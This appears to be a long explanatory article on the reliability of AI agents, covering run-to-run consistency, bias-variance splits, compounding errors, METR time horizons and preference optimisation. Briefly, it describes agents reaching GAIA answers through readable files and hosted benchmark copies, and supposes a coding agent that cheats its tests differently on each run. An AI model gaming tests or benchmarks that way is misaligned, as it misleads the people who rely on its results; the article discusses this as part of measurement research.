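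Among the 15 agents on GAIA, those with mid-range accuracy are the least consistent. The four agents with accuracy above 65% have outcome consistency of 0.83 or 0.84, and the two least accurate have 0.82 and 0.84. The nine in between range from 0.58 to 0.76. This pattern is partly an artefact of the score, because an agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has little room to vary.

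A large mistake in the early preprint's consistency score gave 0 to every task whose runs had mixed results. The Princeton researchers divided the estimated variance of a task's runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate. The estimate was too large by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1) for *K* runs, so the ratio exceeded 1 whenever even one run disagreed with the others. This made the score negative, and the software recorded it as 0. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in three.

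The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test. The answer was in a file in a directory the agent could read, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail, which would have made an agent look more consistent because it failed those tasks every time. The team fixed all of these problems before publishing the final results.

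### Do better models waver less?

Results from OpenAI's two models suggest that an agent's accuracy can improve a lot while its consistency barely changes. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the number of *τ-bench* tasks that the agent always failed fell from seven or eight to two or three, and the number it always passed rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19. But the number with mixed results only fell from six to five. The contrast is sharper on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 nearly doubled GPT-5.2's accuracy of about 33% but only raised outcome consistency from 0.58 to 0.60. The GPT-5.2 figures for GAIA are inferred from the only row of Princeton's combined leaderboard that fits its *τ-bench* scores.

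Google's models did improve in both accuracy and consistency. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, GAIA accuracy rose from 52.5% to 76.2% and outcome consistency from 0.73 to 0.83. Models from two companies are too few to show which pattern is typical.

Rabanser and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability did improve less, but the size of the difference depends partly on how the scores are built. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and nearly every agent was already close to the maximum on it. As a result, even the lowest-ranked agent scores 0.69 for reliability, with 16.7% accuracy, while the highest-ranked scores 0.87, with 74.6% accuracy. Compared with the lowest-ranked agent, the highest-ranked is about 58% closer to a perfect reliability score and 70% closer to perfect accuracy.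 Reliability therefore still lags, but by less than a chart of the raw scores suggests.

They also report that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs can differ more. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. In Google's results, the smaller Flash models do match or beat the Pro models on outcome consistency in both generations, but the differences are small: two tasks each time on *τ-bench*, and 0.01 or zero on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash also varies its actions more from run to run on *τ-bench* than Gemini 3.1 Pro does, although it is three months newer, so size is not the only difference. The claim that larger models are less consistent deserves less weight than the finding that scale has not fixed inconsistency.

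Rule-breaking has fallen much faster than inconsistency. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found a violation in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 *τ-bench* runs and in 5 of GPT-5.5's. An old model and a new one can therefore have nearly the same number of tasks with mixed results, even though the old one breaks the airline's rules ten times as often. The most common violation for every model is charging or refunding the wrong amount.

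### Same tools, different paths

Agents vary in how they work as well as in whether they succeed. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents take a similar mix of actions from run to run but vary the order, which the researchers interpret as a weakness in planning. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the consistency of its mix of actions and 0.53 for the consistency of their order.

Some of that gap comes from the formulas. Suppose one run makes three searches and an edit, and another makes two searches and two edits. The second run replaces one search with an edit and reorders nothing, yet the mix score is 0.95 and the order score is 0.75. This is because the edit distance counts each changed action in full, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence increases only slightly when the proportions shift a little. A gap between the two scores should therefore be expected even when an agent's planning is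 perfectly stable, and its size is hard to interpret without a baseline.

Cost is less predictable on open-ended work too. GPT-5.5's resource consistency was 0.84 on *τ-bench* and 0.61 on GAIA. A score of 0.61 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half the mean, so a question that costs $1 on average might well cost $0.50 or $1.50. For most models, resource consistency was lower on harder GAIA questions. Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions on hard questions, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "try harder" strategy.

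Two runs can also call the same tools in the same order and still do different things, because the arguments can differ. For example, one run might call `search_flights` with New York as the origin and another with JFK airport. The Princeton mix score counts only types of action, so it misses this difference.

### Can anyone see a failure coming?

An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if its confidence were low when it was likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved a good deal, most clearly in Claude models. In Princeton's combined results, calibration scores range from 0.36 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.93 for the highest. Most agents are still overconfident on τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.7 is the only one that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

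Discrimination has improved much less. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has the highest average accuracy of the 15, scored 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on *τ-bench*. Its calibration scores were about 0.8, so its stated confidence is a fair guide to how often it succeeds overall, but it barely helps users decide which answers to check. GPT-5.5 did better on *τ-bench*, with 0.72. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, so it was slightly more confident when it failed. The *τ-bench* figures are all rough, because a strong agent has only about 15 failed runs there to compare with its successes.

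Rabanser and colleagues also tested what would happen if a user discarded the lowest-confidence answers. On *τ-bench*, this barely beat discarding answers at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability to identify their own failures.

The wording of a request can also cause unexpected failures. In the test, GPT-4o paraphrased requests as a hurried user might write them, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from about 47% to 32%, or 69% of its normal level, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88% of its normal accuracy. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on *τ-bench*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that *τ-bench*'s airline tools leave few valid ways to act on a request, so a slight misreading does less damage there than on the open web, where it can lead the agent to run a different search.

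This result is hard to interpret because the rewritten tasks are not always equivalent to the originals. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewrite asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In a sample from a stronger level of rewriting, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags that the traveller will have "with me", which might mean hand luggage. The software screened out rewrites that were too short, but Rabanser and colleagues don't describe checking that the rewrites kept the original meaning. Some of the measured sensitivity to wording may be a reasonable response to a different request.

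### Splitting error into bias and variance

The mixed tasks in the table are failures that might not happen again on the next attempt. The tasks an agent always fails are a different matter. Statisticians have a standard way to separate the two, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues applied it to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. For an answer *y* that varies from run to run, and a correct answer *y\**,

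$$\mathbb{E}[(y-y^*)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[y]-y^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}[(y-\mathbb{E}[y])^2]$$

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the truth. The second is the variance, which measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total error *incoherence*. It is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes cancel out on average.

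Suppose the correct refund is $100 and three invented agents each handle the case many times.

| Agent's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $80 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Half $80, half $120 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| Half $70, half $110 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.8 |

The first two agents are equally wrong by this measure. The first has probably misread the policy, and somebody can find and correct that mistake, but the second agent's errors don't come from a single misreading.

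The split also works for tasks that an agent simply passes or fails. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, then the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). With three runs per task, variance's estimated share of the error across a benchmark is the number of tasks with mixed results divided by the number of failed runs.

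In the Princeton results, Claude 3 Haiku had 7 mixed tasks and 62 failed runs, so variance accounts for about 0.11 of its error. The share is 0.19 for GPT-5.2 and 0.31 for GPT-5.5. It is 0.25 and 0.27 for Google's two Flash models, and 0.43 and 0.45 for its two Pro models. By this measure, most of the error of all seven agents is repeated failure on the same tasks, though chance accounts for more of the error in the stronger OpenAI model and in Google's larger models. With 26 tasks, moving one task to another group would noticeably change some of these figures. Pass/fail results also hide some of the randomness, because an agent that fails a task in a different way each time counts as biased.

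Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, SWE-bench coding tasks, and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. They sampled each model repeatedly on the same input to measure how much of its error was systematic and how much was random.

Their most consistent result is that incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, rose with the number of reasoning tokens the model used or the number of actions it took on a coding task. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this by itself, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Incoherence was much higher when a model happened to reason for longer than usual. However, raising the reasoning budget through the model's settings reduced incoherence a little.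 Long reasoning may therefore be more a symptom of incoherence than a cause, since a model that is uncertain about its answer is likely both to reason for longer and to give different answers on different attempts.

The effect of model scale varied. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed the same or rose. Hägele and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a simple curved surface. As model size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error).

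Averaging several attempts (ensembling) lowered incoherence, as theory predicts. The mean of *n* independent answers has the same bias as a single answer but 1/*n* of the variance. If the third refund agent averaged four answers each time, its bias would stay at $10, but its variance would fall from 400 to 100. This would reduce its error from 500 to 200 and its incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5.

In most tasks, an agent can't directly combine the results of repeated attempts. Two flight bookings can't be averaged, and an agent can't cancel the same ticket four times and keep the best result. It could vote on what to do before acting, but voting makes the most common answer more likely to be chosen, even when that answer is wrong. If an agent's wrong attempts all give the same answer, a majority vote over three attempts raises its accuracy to 74% when it is right two times in three, but lowers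 it to 26% when it is right one time in three.

### Objections to the "hot mess"

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect that as AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents and less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that this makes it more important to study training that rewards the wrong thing.

One of RobertM's objections in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (LessWrong, February 2026) is that the Anthropic paper's abstract highlights settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although they were less incoherent in most settings. The abstract does say that the effect of scale depends on the experiment, so this is a fairer criticism of the publicity around the paper than of the paper itself.

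RobertM's complaint about the word "incoherence" matters more. In ordinary English an incoherent agent is a confused one, but here incoherence is variance as a share of error, which can rise even as an agent becomes more accurate and more consistent. On a pass/fail task, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a variance of 0.24 and an error of 0.4, so its incoherence is 0.6. If its success rate rises to 90%, variance falls to 0.09 and error to 0.1, but incoherence rises to 0.9. This effect explains at least part of the rise in incoherence from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5.

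The same arithmetic doesn't account for the finding about length. On a pass/fail measure, a lower success rate reduces incoherence, so if longer attempts simply failed more often, their errors should look less random. It is still better to compare agents on variance and error separately than on the ratio alone.

RobertM also argues that the experiments cannot support predictions about how future systems will be misaligned, and would not have done so even if the results had been the opposite. This seems right, because the split describes outcomes, and an agent with a constant aim can produce varied outcomes. For example, a coding agent might try to cheat its tests on every run, using a different trick each time that sometimes works and sometimes breaks the program. Its results would vary widely, and a high incoherence score would not show that its aim had stayed the same.

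## Do small errors compound over a long run?

A coding agent may take a hundred steps to fix one bug. The simplest estimate of its chance of success assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the task needs all $t$ of them, the run succeeds with probability $p^t$. A 100-step run would then succeed about 37% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time.

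Turned around, the formula gives the longest run an agent can complete at a chosen success rate $s$, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write as

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. That gain of 0.9 percentage points would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the run ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress on long tasks can be fast even when progress on short benchmarks looks slow.

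### What the assumptions do

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, that the agent never recovers and that any error is fatal. All four assumptions fail in real runs, which can make the formula's estimate too high or too low.

If some steps in a task are less reliable than others, a run is less likely to succeed than if every step had the same average success rate. For example, if 99 steps always succeed and one always fails, the average is 99%, but every run fails. Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If steps succeed 99.9% of the time in half the tasks and 98.1% in the other half, the average is again 99%, but 53% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if every step in every task succeeded 99% of the time.

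When errors come in bursts, more runs also have no errors. If an agent still averages one error per 100 steps but makes its errors five at a time, it averages one burst per 500 steps, and about 82% of 100-step runs contain no error.

An agent's ability to recover from errors matters as much as its accuracy. If an agent makes an error on one step in a hundred but repairs nine errors in ten before they do damage, it has a fatal error on one step in a thousand. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then about 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. The result is the same if nine errors in ten are harmless, such as an unnecessary lookup.

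### Errors that lead somewhere unfamiliar

An error can also make the next one more likely, which is a known weakness of training by imitation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross et al., 2010) addressed this problem well before language-model agents existed.

Suppose a model learns from an expert's runs and makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert also met. After a mistake it may be in a situation that none of the examples covered, where nothing limits its error rate. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 of a run of $T$ steps then costs $T$ mistakes, one at step 2 costs $T-1$, and so on, so the expected total is at most

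$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

The ceiling on the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the run's length. With a per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%, the ceiling is about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and 20 in 200 steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the ceilings would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The bound is a worst case, and an agent that recovers after a few bad steps stays far below it. The bound also counts mistakes rather than failed runs. This kind of compounding adds many mistakes to runs that have already gone wrong, but it doesn't make such runs more common. In the 100-step example, at least 90% of runs contain no mistake.

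The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, called DAgger, is to train on the situations the learner itself gets into. The learner attempts the task, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on the enlarged set of examples and tries again. The ceiling on mistakes then grows only in proportion to the run's length, provided that an expert who took over after a mistake could put it right cheaply. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

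In the flight task, if an agent is fine-tuned only on runs without errors, its fine-tuning data never shows `cancel_reservation` succeeding and `book_reservation` then timing out. Training on the agent's own attempts would eventually include that situation. But if the last seat has gone, even an expert can't repair the mistake, and the guarantee weakens. Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains on the agent's own attempts by design, while DPO does so only if its pairs come from the agent's own runs.

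### A half-life for agents

Step counts are hard to compare across agents because one agent may do in a single call what another does in five. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, instead measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

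Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is its 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element: doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. Failure risk per unit of time is called the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model.

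The model's only adjustable parameter is $h$, so it is easy to test. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original METR study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to his model's prediction, given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

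Human success rates don't fit the constant-hazard model either. Ord notes that the human success rate in METR's data was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. He gives 6.25% as the model's prediction for 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task doubles in length. Under a constant hazard, the rate halves every hour and a half, or eight times in 12 hours, so the prediction should be about 0.4% and the gap is wider than he thought.

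Ord withdrew the hypothesis in a later post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Newer analyses had added a second parameter, $\kappa$, to the curve, making it $\exp(-(t/s)^\kappa)$, where $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when $\kappa = 1$ and appears to fall as the task goes on when $\kappa$ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites $\kappa$ estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

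### Does the risk fall, or do the tasks differ?

A falling hazard rate could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on, which would be good news. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve without any such improvement, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper.

A hypothetical agent could have a hazard that stays constant during each task but differs between tasks. If its half-life were 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%, its 80% horizon over the whole set would be 28 minutes and its 50% horizon would be 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Across the set, the hazard would seem to fall with time only because the tasks the agent had not failed within the first hour would mostly be the easy ones.

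METR's way of fitting the curve matters too. It doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately, but reads both horizons off one smooth curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

in which the ratio of the two is always $4^{-1/\beta}$. A few failures on short tasks, or a few successes on very long ones, make the curve flatter, which lowers $\beta$ and pushes the two horizons apart. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a $\beta$ of about 0.58. Zhao's own fits to METR's data give 1.07 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, or ratios of 0.27 and 0.29. Those are close to the half-life prediction, so newer models don't all depart from it. Zhao also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Anyone using an 80% horizon to decide what to delegate should treat it as very rough.

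Zhao proves, for a broad class of statistical models, that no curve of this kind can show that an agent's hazard falls during a task. The curve can count against a falling hazard, because in that class a $\beta$ above 1, as in the fits for o3 and GPT-5, implies a rising one. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help distinguish a falling hazard from a constant or rising one. If the hazard is constant within each task, requiring success on both of two runs has the same effect as doubling the task's length, since $2^{-t/h}$ squared is $2^{-2t/h}$. This is true of each task, and so of any mixture of tasks that is the same at every length. The horizon for two successes should then be half the ordinary one. It should be less than half if the hazard falls during a task, and more than half if it rises.

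Zhao applied this test to METR's two public releases of run-by-run data, and no analysis pointed clearly to a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao avoided shared glitches by comparing only runs launched at different times. The results from the newer release are less clear. Zhao could make the same comparison for five of its strongest models, and it pointed to a rising hazard for three. On tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

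These results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. The test treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a longer one. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for an agent as one-hour tasks, the hazard will seem to rise even if nothing deteriorates during a run. Zhao's analysis is enough to reject the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on, but not to show that they become more likely to.

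### When errors breed errors

Finding out whether small errors compound requires looking at individual steps. Sinha and colleagues designed a task for this, to separate execution (carrying out a plan) from planning (deciding what to do). They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a list. On each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. Because the task supplied both the plan, through the words, and the knowledge, through the dictionary, the model only had to execute.

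Of the seven open models tested first, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, five were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could do a single step just as well.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors alone could not explain the fall. The cause was either the growing context or the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To find out which, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

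Both causes contributed. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further the more errors the history contained, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation of its context will continue a history full of mistakes by making more.

Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Switching on reasoning prevented this drop in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was correct.

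This has two plausible explanations, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Or they may be protected because the software removes their reasoning in earlier turns from the context, so they start each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

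Other remedies did less well:

- Telling models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checking used up its context sooner. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which often made new mistakes while checking.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn brought only a small gain.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but only because the latest total contains everything this task requires. An airline agent that forgot the first half of a conversation might forget the customer's budget.

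Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. Without it, none of the models managed more than about six additions at 80% accuracy, while with it GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If errors were independent, these results would mean about one error in 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps respectively. These are all 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than handling a customer, so the differences between the models are more informative than the totals.

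Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it can't shorten the stretch of correct work before that error and doesn't by itself explain why long runs fail. If any error is fatal, the run has already failed and self-conditioning makes no difference. It harms only runs that could still have recovered, which makes it a practical example of the problem that Ross and colleagues described.

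Self-conditioning may matter more in real agent tasks than in the adding task, because recoverable errors are common in them. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. In one WebShop run, an early mistake led the agent to endlessly reword its search and page through irrelevant results.

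These shares are rough. The researchers searched for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, but didn't alter the histories of these runs as they had in the adding task. An agent that misreads an instruction will also repeat its mistake, and would have done so even if the earlier mistakes had been removed from its history. The same uncertainty applies to repeated-call loops, in which the agent's own earlier calls fill the context.

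*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar decline in long agent runs. On average, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. The paper presents this decline as a rising hazard, but a hazard is the risk of a first error among runs that have not yet had one. The average for the last third also includes runs that went wrong much earlier. The decline could therefore come entirely from agents failing to recover, with no change in the risk of a first error. Later steps may also be harder.

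### Ten models on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on whole tasks in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs.

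In the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the two intermediate lengths, and 52.1% on the longest. The type of work mattered as much as the length. The study's graceful degradation score, which gives partial credit for completed parts of a task, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

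This is probably because how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps it requires. Document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas software tasks of that length needed 15 to 25. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. This measure is better than minutes for studying compounding errors.

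The reliability decay curve plots success against task length. Khanal and colleagues define it using pass^k but publish it for average success, so it shows how capability declines with length more than how consistency does. It is still useful for choosing a model, because rankings change with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but ranked fourth on the longest, at 66.7%. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost equal on short tasks, but Llama was 20 points ahead on the longest.

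Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, but by their own method, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. They treat a 30-minute to 2-hour task as four times as long as a short one, so a model's predicted success rate is its short-task rate raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, the prediction is 33% and the actual rate was 22%. Across all ten models, the average short-task rate gives a prediction of 34%, and the actual average was 50.5%.

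Their explanation for faster decline, that errors cluster within a run, also has the effect backwards. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors, as in the example of bursts of five, so it should slow the decline. Their evidence is that as tasks get longer, more runs fail before finishing even the first part, with the share rising from 1% to 25% for GLM-4.5 Air. But an agent that fails at the start hasn't had time to accumulate errors, so this suggests that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning.

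The variance amplification factor compares how much success varies on long tasks with how much it varies on short ones. Khanal and colleagues found high values for their four best models and recommend choosing models that combine strong long-task performance with a high factor. However, the variance of a pass/fail result depends mostly on the success rate $p$, through $p(1-p)$, and this formula alone reproduces most of their figures.

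| Model | Success on the two shorter groups | Success on the two longer groups | Reported factor | Ratio of $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

An agent that succeeded 94% of the time at every length would have a factor of about 1, which would count against it under the recommendation.

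The fourth measure, the meltdown onset point, is meant to detect when an agent's behaviour breaks down. It is the first step at which the variety of tools in the last five calls rises above a threshold. On the longest tasks, two of the best models had the most meltdowns, DeepSeek V3 in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. Khanal and colleagues think that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them.

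High rates may simply reflect agents using more of their tools. An agent crosses the threshold when it uses at least four different tools in five calls, which a competent agent might do by searching, opening a page, running a script and saving the result. An agent that repeats the same call forever never crosses it, because it uses only one tool.

The second harness gave agents a notepad whose contents stayed in view on every turn. It improved none of the ten models on the longer tasks and made six of them worse. Every run limited the number of steps and the total text the model could process, and taking notes used some of both. The result is evidence against using this notepad under tight limits, but it doesn't show that memory is harmful in general. The limits may also explain some of the decline on longer tasks.

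Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this would raise success to the short-task rate, but if every part has to succeed, the whole task will succeed less often than a single part. At Qwen3 30B's short-task rate of 75.8%, four parts would all succeed 33% of the time, no better than its 34.3% success rate on the longest tasks. Splitting helps if something checks each part and allows another try. One retry per part would raise success to 79% if the second attempt is independent of the first.

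### Failures cluster, and agents sometimes recover

Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent, because failures concentrate in particular tasks. Zhao cites two analyses that show this. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that when one model ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Merlet Echavarría found that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single success, whereas under a constant hazard it would be four times shorter.

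Repeating tasks an agent has completed successfully is therefore safer than the independent-step formula implies, but retrying tasks it has failed is less useful. In the split task, the 79% figure would be too high if the agent couldn't do one of the four parts at all.

Agents recover from some errors, and they seem to have got better at it. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by a newer model. The older model tended to repeat the action that had failed, while the newer one was much more likely to adapt after a mistake. A small sample of failed runs can't give a recovery rate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that recovery was still rare in 2026.

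The two findings may be compatible, since recovery depends on whether the environment makes an error obvious. A coding agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, but a refund of the wrong amount goes through without an error message. Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled where such feedback was missing.

To measure recovery properly, researchers need to record setbacks as well as outcomes. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a survival game in which an agent's losses carry over. An agent might lose a fight and have to change its tactics, or lack the materials for a tool and have to collect them. For each kind of setback, the paper records whether the agent recovered, failed to recover or never met the problem. Without the last category, an agent that avoided a setback would look the same as one that failed to recover from it.

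## Why might preference optimisation make an agent steadier?

Two runs of a task are most likely to diverge where the model assigns substantial probability to more than one action. Preference optimisation usually shifts probability towards one of the options, so in theory it should make an agent's choices more repeatable. The size of the effect depends on the reward gap between the options and on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

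### The policy that training aims for

RLHF and DPO aim for the same policy, meaning the same set of probabilities for the possible responses to each context. For a single context, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the trained model matches the reference model and grows as the two become more different. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

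The formula behind DPO gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

To see why no other policy does better, replace $r(y)$ in the first equation with $\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. The reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Every other policy therefore scores lower than $\pi^*$.

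Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent picks tool A with probability 0.6 and tool B with probability 0.4, and that the reward for A is higher by 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2}$, or about 11, which makes the probability of A 0.92. Two runs agree if both pick A or both pick B, so their chance of agreeing rises from $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ to 0.85.

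| | Before training | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of tool A | 60% | 92% | 99.997% |
| Two runs agree on one choice | 52% | 85% | 99.99% |
| Two runs agree on ten independent choices | 0.1% | 19% | 99.9% |

The last column is closer to common practice. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1.

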